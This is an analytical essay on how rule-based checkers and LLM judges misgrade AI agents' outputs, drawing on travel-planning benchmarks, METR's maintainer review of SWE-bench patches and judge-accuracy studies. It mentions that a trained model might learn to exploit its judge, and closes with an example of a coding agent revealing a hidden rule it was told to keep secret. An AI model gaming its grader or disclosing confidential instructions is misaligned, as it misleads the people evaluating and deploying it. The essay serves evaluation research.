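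A plan that doesn't beat a highly rated itinerary may still be good, so the 35% for GPT-4o doesn't estimate how many of its passing plans are good. The verdicts also come from models, two of which judged their own plans among others. When the researchers ranked 100 plans by hand, the models' combined verdict had a precision of 61.29% and a recall of 90.48%. These figures would fit a sample in which the models declared 31 wins, 19 of them correctly, and people found 21, which would mean the models declared about 50% more wins than people did. The difference between 7.5% and 7.8% is only two plans out of 703, too small to rank GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 with such a judge. The gap between passing and winning is much larger, and correcting for the surplus wins would widen it.

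### What travellers ask for

Language models wrote the requests in both TravelPlanner and TripTailor, and each request sets out a budget and other requirements. *TripScore* reports what people type when they plan their own trips. Five of its seven authors work for the travel company Trip.com Group, and the data come from a planning application they run, which logged more than 300,000 requests in one month. In 39.3% of these, the user gave only the destinations and the length of the trip. Another 38.3% were free-form requests, such as a trip around a meeting, a day-by-day list of sights or a Harry Potter trail. In the remaining 22.4%, the user ticked detailed preferences that resemble a benchmark's constraints.

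Those shares partly reflect the design of the form, since more requests would include a budget if the application required one. Still, a checker that tests stated constraints would have had very little to test in the largest group of requests.

Interviews with eight travellers and nine professional travel agents in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* help explain why people specify so little. Some travellers learned what they wanted only by looking at options. One who was planning a trip to Japan saw a photograph of red maple leaves and began searching for places where the autumn colour would last until she arrived. Another, who was travelling with a child, filtered for child-friendly restaurants. A rule checking for that label would have accepted all the results, but the traveller rejected one because a reviewer had called it the noisiest restaurant they had ever visited.

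Other needs concern the plan as a whole. One traveller mentioned a general interest in museums and got an AI itinerary with four museum visits in three days. That itinerary would pass TravelPlanner's rule against repeated attractions if the four museums were different. Another traveller liked energetic activities in the morning and quiet ones in the evening. A third deliberately left restaurants undecided because she had faced long waiting lists on an earlier trip, so her plan would fail a completeness rule that required a named restaurant for every meal.

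Human travel agents learn about such needs by talking with clients. One asks new clients about a memorable experience on a past trip, and if they describe a meal in Paris, she concludes that food matters to them. A scripted checker cannot discover needs this way, but an LLM agent that asked good questions could, and the answers could then become rules for the checker.

The interview sample is too small to show how often any of this happens. The travellers tried the AI tools, Gemini and Tripadvisor's planner, for about half an hour each in the summer of 2024, and the tools of late 2026 may ask more and better questions.

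### Experts choose between two passing plans

*TripScore* also asked professionals to compare plans that had already passed. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B planned trips for 3,000 requests, and the study kept 1,468 pairs in which both plans had passed a scripted rule check. This check also covers opening hours and journey times, so it is stricter than TravelPlanner's and would reject the Ithaca itinerary.

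The judges were 203 professional trip designers with at least two years' experience. Three of them compared each pair of plans, always for destinations they knew. Each could choose either plan or answer that neither was satisfactory. Two experts gave the same answer 71.69% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 59.00% of the pairs. Random answers would have produced agreement rates of about 33% and 11%.

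So plans that a checker scores equally often differ in ways that professionals can see and largely agree on. Because they don't agree fully, no single score could match all of their judgments. *TripScore* does not report how often the experts found neither plan satisfactory, which would have been close to a direct measure of false accepts.

What the study offers instead is a score that tries to predict the experts' choices. For a plan that gets through the gate,

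$$R = 2 + w_3\,\bar{S}_{\text{soft}} + w_4\,\bar{S}_{\text{pref}}$$

Here $\bar{S}_{\text{soft}}$ is a weighted average of seven general quality measures, and $\bar{S}_{\text{pref}}$ measures how well the plan fits the traveller's preferences. Both lie between 0 and 1. A plan with a format error gets −3, and one that breaks a commonsense rule gets 0, so a failing plan cannot outscore a passing one. Scripts compute five of the seven quality measures, including whether each day has between four and ten hours of activities and whether the traveller changes hotels needlessly. A language model rates the other two, coverage of famous landmarks and variety of attractions.

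The researchers tried many combinations of weights and kept the one that best matched the majority of experts. With Gemini-3-flash providing the language-model ratings, the resulting score matched the experts' choice in 60.29% of pairs with a clear winner, compared with 50% for guessing. With the stronger Gemini-3.1-Pro, it matched 61.22%, while the same model got 60.09% when it read both plans and chose one. Models that rated one plan at a time reached 52% at most, partly because they gave many ties, which count as errors. A bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, gave a range of 53% to 67% for the score's agreement with the experts, so its advantage over the best language-model judge could easily be chance.

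*TripScore* also presents the 60.29% agreement as about 82% of what human reliability allows. The formula for this adjustment applies to agreement with a single expert who has three options, but the 60.29% is agreement with a majority verdict on pairs with a winner, where only two answers are possible. By the same formula, a coin toss, which would agree 50% of the time, reaches 66% of what human reliability allows. The unadjusted figure is the better guide, and it shows that even a score fitted to expert opinion with a language model's help predicts the better of two passing plans only modestly well.

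### When rules alone lose track of quality

Removing the language-model ratings from the score shows what the rules contribute by themselves. The researchers ranked their planning systems by the full score and then by parts of it, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This statistic is the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

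| Ranking compared with the full score | Minimal requests | Free-form requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| Gate plus language-model ratings alone | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Everything except the rating of how well the plan fulfils the request | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The rules ranked about 92% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the full score on minimal requests, but only about 46% on free-form requests, which is no better than a random ranking.

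The source of the needs explains this. The researchers took minimal requests, in which users had given only destinations and a trip length, and added preferences about budget, pace, physical effort and types of attraction. They drew these preferences from a fixed list in which every item has a rule, so the rules cover all of them by design. In a free-form request the user can want anything, and a language model judges whether the plan delivers it, in a single rating that the rules-only score leaves out.

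That rating is also heavily weighted. For free-form requests it can add up to 1.4 points, while the seven general measures together can add at most 1. Much of the drop to −0.07 occurs because the rules-only ranking omits the largest part of the full score it is compared with. Since the comparison is with that score and not with the experts' judgments, it does not show that experts would rank the systems as the full score does. The experts' choices do support the weighting indirectly, because the researchers fitted the weights to those choices and the fit settled on 1.4, the highest value they tried.

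Some of the free-form averages also rest on very few plans, because the ranking uses only requests where both the system and GPT-5.4 produced a passing plan. One solver-based system got the format right on only four of the 219 free-form test requests (1.82%). A tau of −0.07 is best read as showing no visible relation.

Some failures of that solver-based system came from turning a user's request into the wrong rule. One user asked for a trip around Beijing with a meeting all day tomorrow and a rest on Thursday. The system required visits to attractions named "Meeting" and "Rest", found none, and returned no plan. For a user who wanted to spend a night on the train, it wrote a rule that the train must leave after 23:00 or arrive before 06:00, which excludes an ordinary sleeper that runs from 20:00 to 08:00. Few of the system's free-form plans were correctly formatted, but all of those satisfied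 the commonsense rules.

### Training on rules, and what users accepted

The same paper contains the best evidence for the opposing view. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, using only the scripted part of the score as the reward. They left out the ratings from a language-model judge because Qwen3-14B might have learned to exploit the judge. If following the rules were unrelated to quality, this training should not have made experts like the plans any better.

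The model first learned to imitate 2,094 GPT-5.4 plans that had passed the gate. One version was then trained to imitate its own highest-scoring plans. Another went from the first imitation stage to reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each request. Experts compared each version's plans with GPT-5.4's, only on requests where both plans passed the gate, and only unanimous verdicts counted.

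| Version of Qwen3-14B | Preferred to GPT-5.4, minimal requests | Preferred to GPT-5.4, free-form requests |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 29.9% | 21.5% |
| After imitating GPT-5.4 | 45.1% | 38.6% |
| After also imitating its own best plans | 49.6% | 43.9% |
| After imitating GPT-5.4, then reinforcement learning on rules | 52.3% | 48.7% |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from imitating GPT-5.4. Reinforcement learning then added 7 points on minimal requests and 10 on free-form ones. Both plans in every comparison had passed the gate, so the gain reflects better passing plans, not just fewer invalid ones. Its exact size is uncertain because it comes from a single training run and the experts never directly compared the imitation model with the final one.

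*TripScore* concludes that mastering checkable feasibility is a sufficient foundation for quality. This goes too far, because the reward covered much more than feasibility. It included rules for overfull days, scattered attractions and needless hotel changes, weighted to match expert choices. A model rewarded for sensible pacing will probably write better-paced plans for free-form requests too. This is compatible with a tau of −0.07, since the same rules can improve one model's plans and still fail to show which of two quite different systems better understood a request. On free-form plans that passed, the trained model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on the scripted measures (1.91 to 1.88) and slightly lower on the language-model ones (2.11 to 2.15).

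Trip.com then replaced an unnamed commercial model in its planning application with the trained model. Users accepted 16.1% of the new model's plans, compared with 7.35% of the old one's. Among plans that satisfied the user's stated constraints, acceptance rose from 18.9% to 32.6%. If the second measure means what it appears to, it supports the use of rule checks, because users accepted plans that met their constraints about 2.6 times as often as plans in general with the old model, and twice as often with the new one.

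*TripScore* calls this an A/B test, a comparison in which chance decides which version each user gets. But it does not describe how the company assigned users, and the old model produced 425,784 itineraries while the new one produced only 113,783. Such an unequal split is common when a company tries out a new system cautiously. It could also mean that the two models ran in different weeks or served different users, in which case season or destination might explain part of the rise. The company also had an interest in the result. A doubling across half a million itineraries is still hard to dismiss, but the test compared two whole models, so it cannot isolate the effect of the rules. Users may also accept a plan on a screen and then not enjoy the trip.

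### Writing rules for what nobody said

One way to cover needs that have no rules is to write more rules, as *TREK* does for needs that the traveller leaves unsaid. It defines 13 types of traveller, such as families with children, elderly people and disabled travellers, and links each to facilities that their hotel or other bookings should have. The agent has to infer these facilities from the description of the traveller, and a script then looks for them in the database.

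GPT-5.6 produced a physically executable plan for 86.3% of the 533 solvable tasks, with every visit in opening hours and every journey possible in the time allowed. It met all the traveller's needs, stated and unstated, on only 50.7% of the tasks, and got everything right on 46.2%. It failed most often on unstated needs, missing at least one on 53.7% of the tasks that had any. Its failure rate on every other kind of requirement was 13.3% or lower.

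Weaker agents don't all follow this pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2's plans met all needs on 30.2% of tasks but were executable on only 14.1%. For an agent like that, a feasibility checker still finds most of the faults. Once agents routinely pass such a checker, most of the remaining failures are ones it cannot find.

The traveller types reflect what the benchmark's designers think people need, so GPT-5.6 fails when its plans don't match those assumptions. The assumptions can be wrong. An earlier version of TREK ruled out nineteen combinations of traveller types as incompatible, until an audit found that several of these rules encoded stereotypes about age or disability. Fifteen annotators rated the benchmark's reference plans for realism and executability, giving them an average of 4.25 out of 5, and the researchers revised the plans that scored poorly. A plan can therefore get a perfect score and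 also seem realistic to people. But nobody rated the agents' own perfect-scoring plans, so we don't know whether people would find those realistic.

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also estimates how a trip would feel. Scripts check feasibility, stated requirements and preferences such as pace. A traveller who wants to relax, for example, should see at most three attractions a day. Four language models then play the traveller and rate each activity for fatigue, rush, weather, cost and interest. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, the best of 18 models overall, scored 0.88 on feasibility and 0.90 on stated requirements, but 0.39 on the scripted measure of comfort and pace. Nearly all of its plans had some problem with pace (99%) and some fatigue (97%).

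Those last two percentages are weaker evidence against the plans than they seem. A fault that appears in 99% of plans does little to distinguish good plans from bad ones, and Gemini's overall simulated experience of 0.51 corresponds to about 3 on the original five-point scale, which is acceptable under the rubric. Across the 18 models, feasibility ranged from 0.43 to 0.88, while simulated experience stayed between 0.48 and 0.52. The model with the lowest feasibility scored slightly higher than Gemini on simulated experience. Feasible plans may be no more pleasant than infeasible ones, or the simulated travellers may give every plan a middling score. Human reviewers found the simulators' reasons and scores consistent with the itinerary and the rubric in 93% of the cases they checked, but this does not show that real travellers would feel the same. The scripted pace score is firmer evidence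 than the simulated ratings.

*WorldTravel* (2026) also separates feasibility from quality, but defines quality more narrowly, as choosing the right hotel and calculating the right prices. It checks quality only in feasible plans. Its 150 tasks in five European cities each have between 10 and 23 interlocking requirements, such as timed museum entries and lunch closures. When GPT-5.2 received the information as text, it produced feasible plans for 32.67% of the tasks, and those plans met 85.34% of the quality checks. Gemini-2.5-Pro produced feasible plans for only 8% of the tasks, but they met 83.19% of the quality checks, compared with 73.22% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was feasible on 21.33%. The ranking of the models on quality is uncertain, because Gemini's score comes from just 12 plans, probably for the easiest tasks.

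Unlike TravelPlanner, the benchmark also includes a measured human score. On a sample of 30 tasks, people produced feasible plans 77.86% of the time and met 84.76% of the quality checks. GPT-5.2 was about as good as people on the quality checks but far behind on feasibility. Its successor showed the opposite pattern in TREK. The two benchmarks can both be right, because it is much easier to define a correct ticket price than a suitable hotel for a disabled traveller.

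### Good plans that fail

Checkers also reject plans that people would be happy with. Shen and colleagues observe that plans with small faults, such as a slight budget overrun, can still be high quality, and they argue for treating travel constraints as flexible. They don't count these plans, but their results give a rough lower bound on how many there are.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, acting as judges, preferred 22.5% of DeepSeek-V3's plans to the real itinerary. Only 7.8% of its plans both satisfied every rule and won under either kind of judge, so at least 14.7% won with the language-model judges but broke a rule. Some of these deserved to fail, because the judges had no database to check whether a hotel existed. But only 6.7% of DeepSeek-V3's plans were infeasible. So at least 8% of its plans were feasible and beat the real itinerary in the judges' view but failed a rationality rule, which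 is as many as the benchmark counted as successes.

Most of these plans must have failed on meal prices, visit lengths or the budget, since DeepSeek-V3 almost never repeated a restaurant or an attraction. The limits are somewhat artificial. The researchers calculated each budget and meal-price range from the real itinerary and had a model write them into the request, so no traveller chose these figures. Taken literally, the meal rule also fails a plan if a lunch costs less than the range allows. The judges' leniency is partly artificial too, because their instructions were to look favourably on slightly higher costs for a premium experience.

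A strict budget rule matters more when many plans fall just outside it. TREK's budget score declines smoothly as spending rises, to 0.37 at 25% over budget, but a plan needs 1.0 to count as perfect. When its researchers lowered the requirement on every measure to 0.95, which would allow an overrun of about 1.3%, no model gained more than one task, so tiny overruns evidently did not keep its agents from passing. Many travellers would accept a 5% overrun for a better hotel, but that scores 0.82 and would still fail at 0.95, so the test does not show how often such plans were rejected.

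Trip+ treats a budget as a hard requirement if the user names a maximum. If the traveller's profile only suggests a price range, expensive meals and hotels lower the preference score but don't fail the plan.

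## Code that passes its tests, judged by maintainers

*TripScore* asked experts which of two passing itineraries they preferred, but did not report how often they would have rejected both. Open-source maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, decide every day whether to accept someone's work. When a developer proposes a change in a pull request, a maintainer either merges it or asks for revisions. Researchers can therefore ask maintainers whether they would merge code that has passed a checker.

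### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark of this kind. Most studies use a cleaned-up version called SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 projects. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes how the benchmark's makers built it. They collected pull requests from Python projects on GitHub and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and changed at least one test file. At least one test had to fail on the old code and pass on the new. Software engineers then removed tasks with vague issue descriptions or overly restrictive tests.

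The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. As Epoch AI explains, the grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, and the patch must pass both. The "Fail-to-Pass" tests failed before the human fix, so passing them shows that the patch resolves the issue. The "Pass-to-Pass" tests already passed before the fix, so passing them shows that the patch hasn't broken anything they cover. The original human patches all pass both sets, because the makers selected only tasks where they did.

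### Eighteen tasks and no mergeable code

METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, compared test results with its own code review in August 2025. For METR's *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues, 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent could not see the tests the developers had written for their solutions.

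The agent passed all of those tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then picked one run per task at random and reviewed 15 of those runs for five types of failure. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was mergeable as submitted.

| Type of failure | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
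| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-checker or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every run had at least three of these problems. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji in two. Its version passed all 26 tests and worked the same way as the human-written one. But it reimplemented something the library already provided, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix it in 15 minutes.

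On average, the passing runs needed about 26 minutes of repair, a third of the time people had taken to do the tasks from scratch. So the agent probably saved some work, although METR calls these estimates very rough. The evidence that no passing run was mergeable is also weak. If half of all passing runs were mergeable, there would still be about a 6% chance of finding none in a sample of four. The reviewers weren't maintainers of the two projects, and they knew that an agent had written the code. They could compare it with the human solution, but they didn't grade human patches in the same way, so we don't know how many of those would also have failed review.

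METR took the tasks from an earlier experiment in which AI tools had made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower, and it suggested that the gap between tests and review partly explained the slowdown. It is unclear whether the slowdown lasted. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a follow-up experiment gave unreliable results, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

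### Blind review with a human baseline

In March 2026, METR published a larger study that fixed several of these weaknesses. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

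The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged months or years before. METR told them that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for any rejection. They worked in GitHub, as they normally would, but without the usual automatic checks on a pull request, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore whether a patch came with tests of its own. This instruction favoured the agents, since missing tests were the one problem that all four passing runs had in the August study.

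The maintainers approved only about 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68, to account for rejections that a strict reviewer would also give to good human code. A model with a 34% approval rate, for example, gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 points higher than their adjusted approval rates and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted ones.

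Together, those two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers approved their patches on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. So maintainers approved about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, or 58% after adjustment. METR itself says that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches.

### What the adjustment assumes

Dividing by 0.68 applies the correction for an imperfect checker to the maintainers, treating them as rejecting 32% of good patches and never approving a bad one. The 32% figure assumes that all the human patches were good and that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. Assuming that maintainers never approve a bad patch favors the agents. If they approved 5% of bad patches, the estimated share of passing patches that are mergeable would fall from 58% to 55%.

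Blinding only partly protects the second assumption. A maintainer might recognize a human patch that the project had already merged, or guess from a patch's style that a model wrote it. If recognition made reviewers more lenient towards the human patches, the baseline is too high and the agents' adjusted scores are too low. Seeing the same issue repeatedly seems not to have mattered, since approval rates didn't change detectably between rounds of review.

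The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't account for this. By a standard calculation, the true approval rate for such patches could be from about 55% to 80%.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, which assumes that the tests never fail a patch a maintainer would merge. But OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request can reject valid solutions, because their author wrote them to check one particular change. METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and they approved a patch for only one issue (3.7%). METR did not choose these patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%.

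The table shows how far each assumption moves the results, using the averages above.

| Assumption | Gap between test score and merge score | Share of passing patches that are mergeable |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for strict reviewers | 35 points | 39% |
| Baseline of 68% (METR's main result) | 24 points | 58% |
| Baseline of 55% | 16 points | 72% |
| Baseline of 80% | 29 points | 49% |
| Baseline of 68%, maintainers approve 3.7% of failing patches | 22 points | 58% |
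| Baseline of 68%, maintainers approve 19% of failing patches | 12 points | 58% |

The assumption about failing patches matters less than the baseline unless the pilot reviews were badly unrepresentative. It doesn't affect the last column, which is the better guide to what a pass means. The gap in scores can shrink because good patches fail the tests, but that doesn't make the patches that pass any better.

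### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. They rejected others because the patch broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't properly fix the reported issue. A patch that leaves the bug in place is a false accept by the tests' own standard, but a patch that works and doesn't follow the project's conventions is a false accept only if the standard is mergeable code.

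The mix of problems changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, but this difference doesn't show in the test results, where 61 of its patches passed, compared with 60 of Claude Opus 4's.

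Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul told LeadDev that good style is a matter of the maintainer's opinion. The 32% rejection rate for human code that had already been merged partly supports him. But METR also tried a more forgiving standard, counting any passing patch that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches were at or above the 80% mark. The gap between tests and maintainers was still 24 points, this time before any adjustment, so fussiness over final details can't explain most of it.

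Ritter also suggested that the rejections may point to missing tests, and many of the maintainers' requirements can be written as rules. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that maintainers raised during code review into executable tests and runs them separately from the usual functional tests. In one example from the Python library Pydantic, a patch can add the requested feature and still break compatibility. Many repairs that passed the functional tests failed the additional ones. Style checkers already automate another of the five categories in the August study. Part of the gap therefore comes from rules that nobody had included, and adding those is easier than handling requirements that no program can test.

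### One attempt, older models and real merges

Both METR studies graded an agent's first submission. A human contributor would normally get comments and revise, and many of the faults look easy to fix once pointed out. METR says that its results don't show a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and that better prompting might solve many of the problems.

The March sample is also narrow, covering only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so differences between projects can't be separated from differences between reviewers. METR also found that merge scores were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. That difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available when released, so the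 study gives little basis for saying whether the gap is growing.

Records of real pull requests do include revision. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers merged 73.5% of the agent-written requests it studied. That doesn't contradict METR, because the developers using the agents chose what to submit and could improve it during review. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) start from the same concern, that merge and rejection counts may be a poor measure of an agent's ability unless the exchange between reviewer and contributor is also considered.

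Maintainers also make the opposite mistake and approve bad code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured the effect of 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects over the same period. Maintainer approval is a far broader test than SWE-bench's, but because some bad code still passes, the agents' adjusted scores in the March study may be somewhat too high.

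### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated METR's blind review with the models of late 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain. Tests, other scripts and language models apply the criteria. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion for faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the code. The other criteria add to the score according to their weight.

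One task asks for a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The output is identical, so the code would pass a test of the program's behaviour. The maintainer made it a blocker because if someone later changed where the function sends its output, the first line of a warning would go to a different place from the rest.

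In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the top score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. The same models had scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version, which had smaller tasks and fewer blockers. These scores are not merge rates, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points on minor criteria. The share of solutions that clear every blocker is therefore at least as high as the score.

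The scores suggest that current models often fall short of what maintainers want, but they can't show how much of METR's gap remains. Cognition doesn't report how often patches that pass ordinary tests fail its criteria, and it gives no score for human contributors. A human baseline would be especially useful because some of the merged human patches might well fail too. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding subtle faults in that code.

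### How far the result carries over to travel

The travel studies could be improved by adding a human baseline like METR's. TravelPlanner's human plans score 100% on its rules, just as the human patches do on SWE-bench's tests, but maintainers approved only two-thirds of those patches when they saw them without labels. Professional trip designers might be just as strict with human itineraries. None of the travel studies measured this, so we don't know how often reviewers who rejected an agent's plan would also have rejected a good human one.

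The 58% figure doesn't transfer to travel. Unit tests check what the agent's code does when it runs, whereas a travel checker is applied to a description of a trip that nobody has taken. Maintainers also judge a patch partly by the work it will cause other developers over the following years. Someone who needs a program to run once may be happy with code that maintainers would reject, and METR notes that many software projects have lower standards than the large, mature ones it studied. An itinerary usually has to suit only the people going on the trip, whose wishes vary more than a project's conventions and are less often written down. A maintainer could send back a faulty patch for half an hour's work, but travellers may not discover a fault in their itinerary until they are at the airport.

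## Written rules, generated rules and language-model judges compared

Experts and maintainers find faults that scripts miss, but having them grade every attempt an agent makes would cost too much. Two cheaper alternatives to a hand-written script are an LLM judge and a script that a language model writes for the task. Researchers have measured the errors of all three, in some cases on the same outputs.

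### Why rules reject and judges accept

Mathematics gives the cleanest comparison because an answer is either right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that measured a rule checker and an LLM judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems with known answers. The last column is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect grader.

| Grader on MATH-500 | False accepts | False rejects | J |
|---|---|---|---|
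| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| LLM judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

If 30% of a model's answers are correct, the rule checker passes 27% of all the answers, and every answer it passes is correct. The language-model judge passes 49%, and almost half of the answers it passes are wrong.

An answer-matching rule passes only answers that match the reference, so it seldom passes a wrong one. But a correct answer can be written in many ways, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and the rule fails any form its author did not foresee. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers passed by mathematics rule checkers were correct, but the checkers passed only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, the share of correct answers passed fell to between 35% and 58%.

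An LLM judge is flexible enough to recognize that 1/2 equals 0.5, but that flexibility also leads it to accept wrong answers that look right. Judges do worse as models improve, possibly because a capable model's wrong answers usually come with fluent working. One judge without a reference answer rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers, but only 17% of a stronger model's.

Rules can also accept too much when they test a stand-in for what matters. Unit tests, for example, try a program on only a few inputs. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accepted 15.3% of the samples that a larger set of tests rejected, although inspection found only about half of these to be wrong. Most of TravelPlanner's rules also test stand-ins, such as checking that a flight number exists in the database as a proxy for whether the journey makes sense.

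So a rule that matches a known answer tends to reject some correct answers, while one that tests a stand-in for correctness tends to accept some wrong ones. There are exceptions among both rules and models. One mathematics checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, and a model trained to grade mathematics accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what a grader checks and who built it.

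### Web agents and a support desk

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) compares rules and judges on the same web-agent runs, which human experts had reviewed. Of the runs that the rules passed, 83.8% were successful, but the rules passed only 55.9% of all successful runs. For a judge using GPT-4o, the figures were 69.8% and 83.1%.

For every 100 successful runs, then, the rules passed 56 of them and 11 failed runs, for a total of 67, while the judge passed 83 of them and 36 failed runs, for a total of 119. Treating the pass rate as the success rate would understate the agents' success by a third with the rules and overstate it by about a fifth with the judge.

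These averages combine benchmarks with very different results, which *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports separately. On WorkArena, the rules passed 91.9% of successful runs and no failures, but on its sister benchmark, WorkArena++, they passed only 38.5% of successful runs. A judge isn't always more lenient than a script. One using o4-mini was about as strict as the rules. On WebArena, it passed 58.0% of successful runs, compared with 53.8% for the rules, and the two were about equally precise.

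Expert reviewers can be wrong too. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, avoided the need for them by building runs with known faults. In a simulated customer-support desk, a script produced 100 clean runs by following the written procedure exactly: it verified the customer, looked up the order, read the policy, confirmed eligibility, refunded the right amount or escalated the case, and replied. A program then inserted single faults to make 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six fault types.

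| Grader | False accepts | False rejects | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight written rules | 33% | 0% | 0.67 |
| 14-billion-parameter judge, reading only the request and reply | 39% | 33% | 0.28 |
| Same model, checking every step | 14% | 0% | 0.86 |
| Majority vote of three such step-by-step checks | 16% | 1% | 0.83 |
| 8-billion-parameter judge, checking every step | 1% | 100% | −0.01 |

Here the rules passed some faulty runs, the opposite of the error on MATH-500. They caught every fault of four types but missed every fault of the other two: looking up the order again instead of reading the policy, and adding an invented promise to the reply. Mohammadi later tried a rule that required the tools to be used in a set order. It caught all 50 repeated-lookup faults, but it also rejected 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed.

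In four of the six fault types, the reply was identical to the one in the clean run, so a judge reading only the request and reply could not detect the fault. It still flagged 34% to 76% of runs with these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. A high detection rate therefore means little without the rate at which the judge flags clean runs.

When given the whole run and told to check every step, the same model caught all of these faults but still missed most of the invented promises. Mohammadi used four invented sentences, and the judge caught one every time and the other three only once in 42 runs.

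Both models are far behind those of late 2026, so the experiment is better evidence about what information a judge needs than about how accurate judges are now. The judge rejected no clean runs, but its actual false-reject rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's rejections would be correct.

### Judges with one requirement at a time

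Many evaluations now use a rubric, a list of written requirements, and have a judge decide separately whether each one is met. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 such decisions. Each test case included an agent's output, one requirement, and a human label for whether the output met it. The outputs were research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and complete records of coding agents' work, averaging 49,400 tokens.

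The researchers scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on met and unmet requirements. It equals $(1+J)/2$, so guessing scores 50%. The best judge on research reports, Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7%, and the best on coding, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, which were partly based on their own answers. So the best judges were about as reliable as a trained annotator.

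Small error rates build up when an output has to meet every requirement. If a judge is right 89.4% of the time on each of ten requirements, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right for only 33% of outputs. At 94.7% accuracy per requirement, it gets all ten right for 58%.

A judge can miss the specific requirement it is meant to check. In one example based on a real case, a coding agent had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused and explained the rule. The judge was supposed to check that the agent did not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. It passed the agent for refusing to reveal the key, which was good behaviour but not relevant to that requirement.

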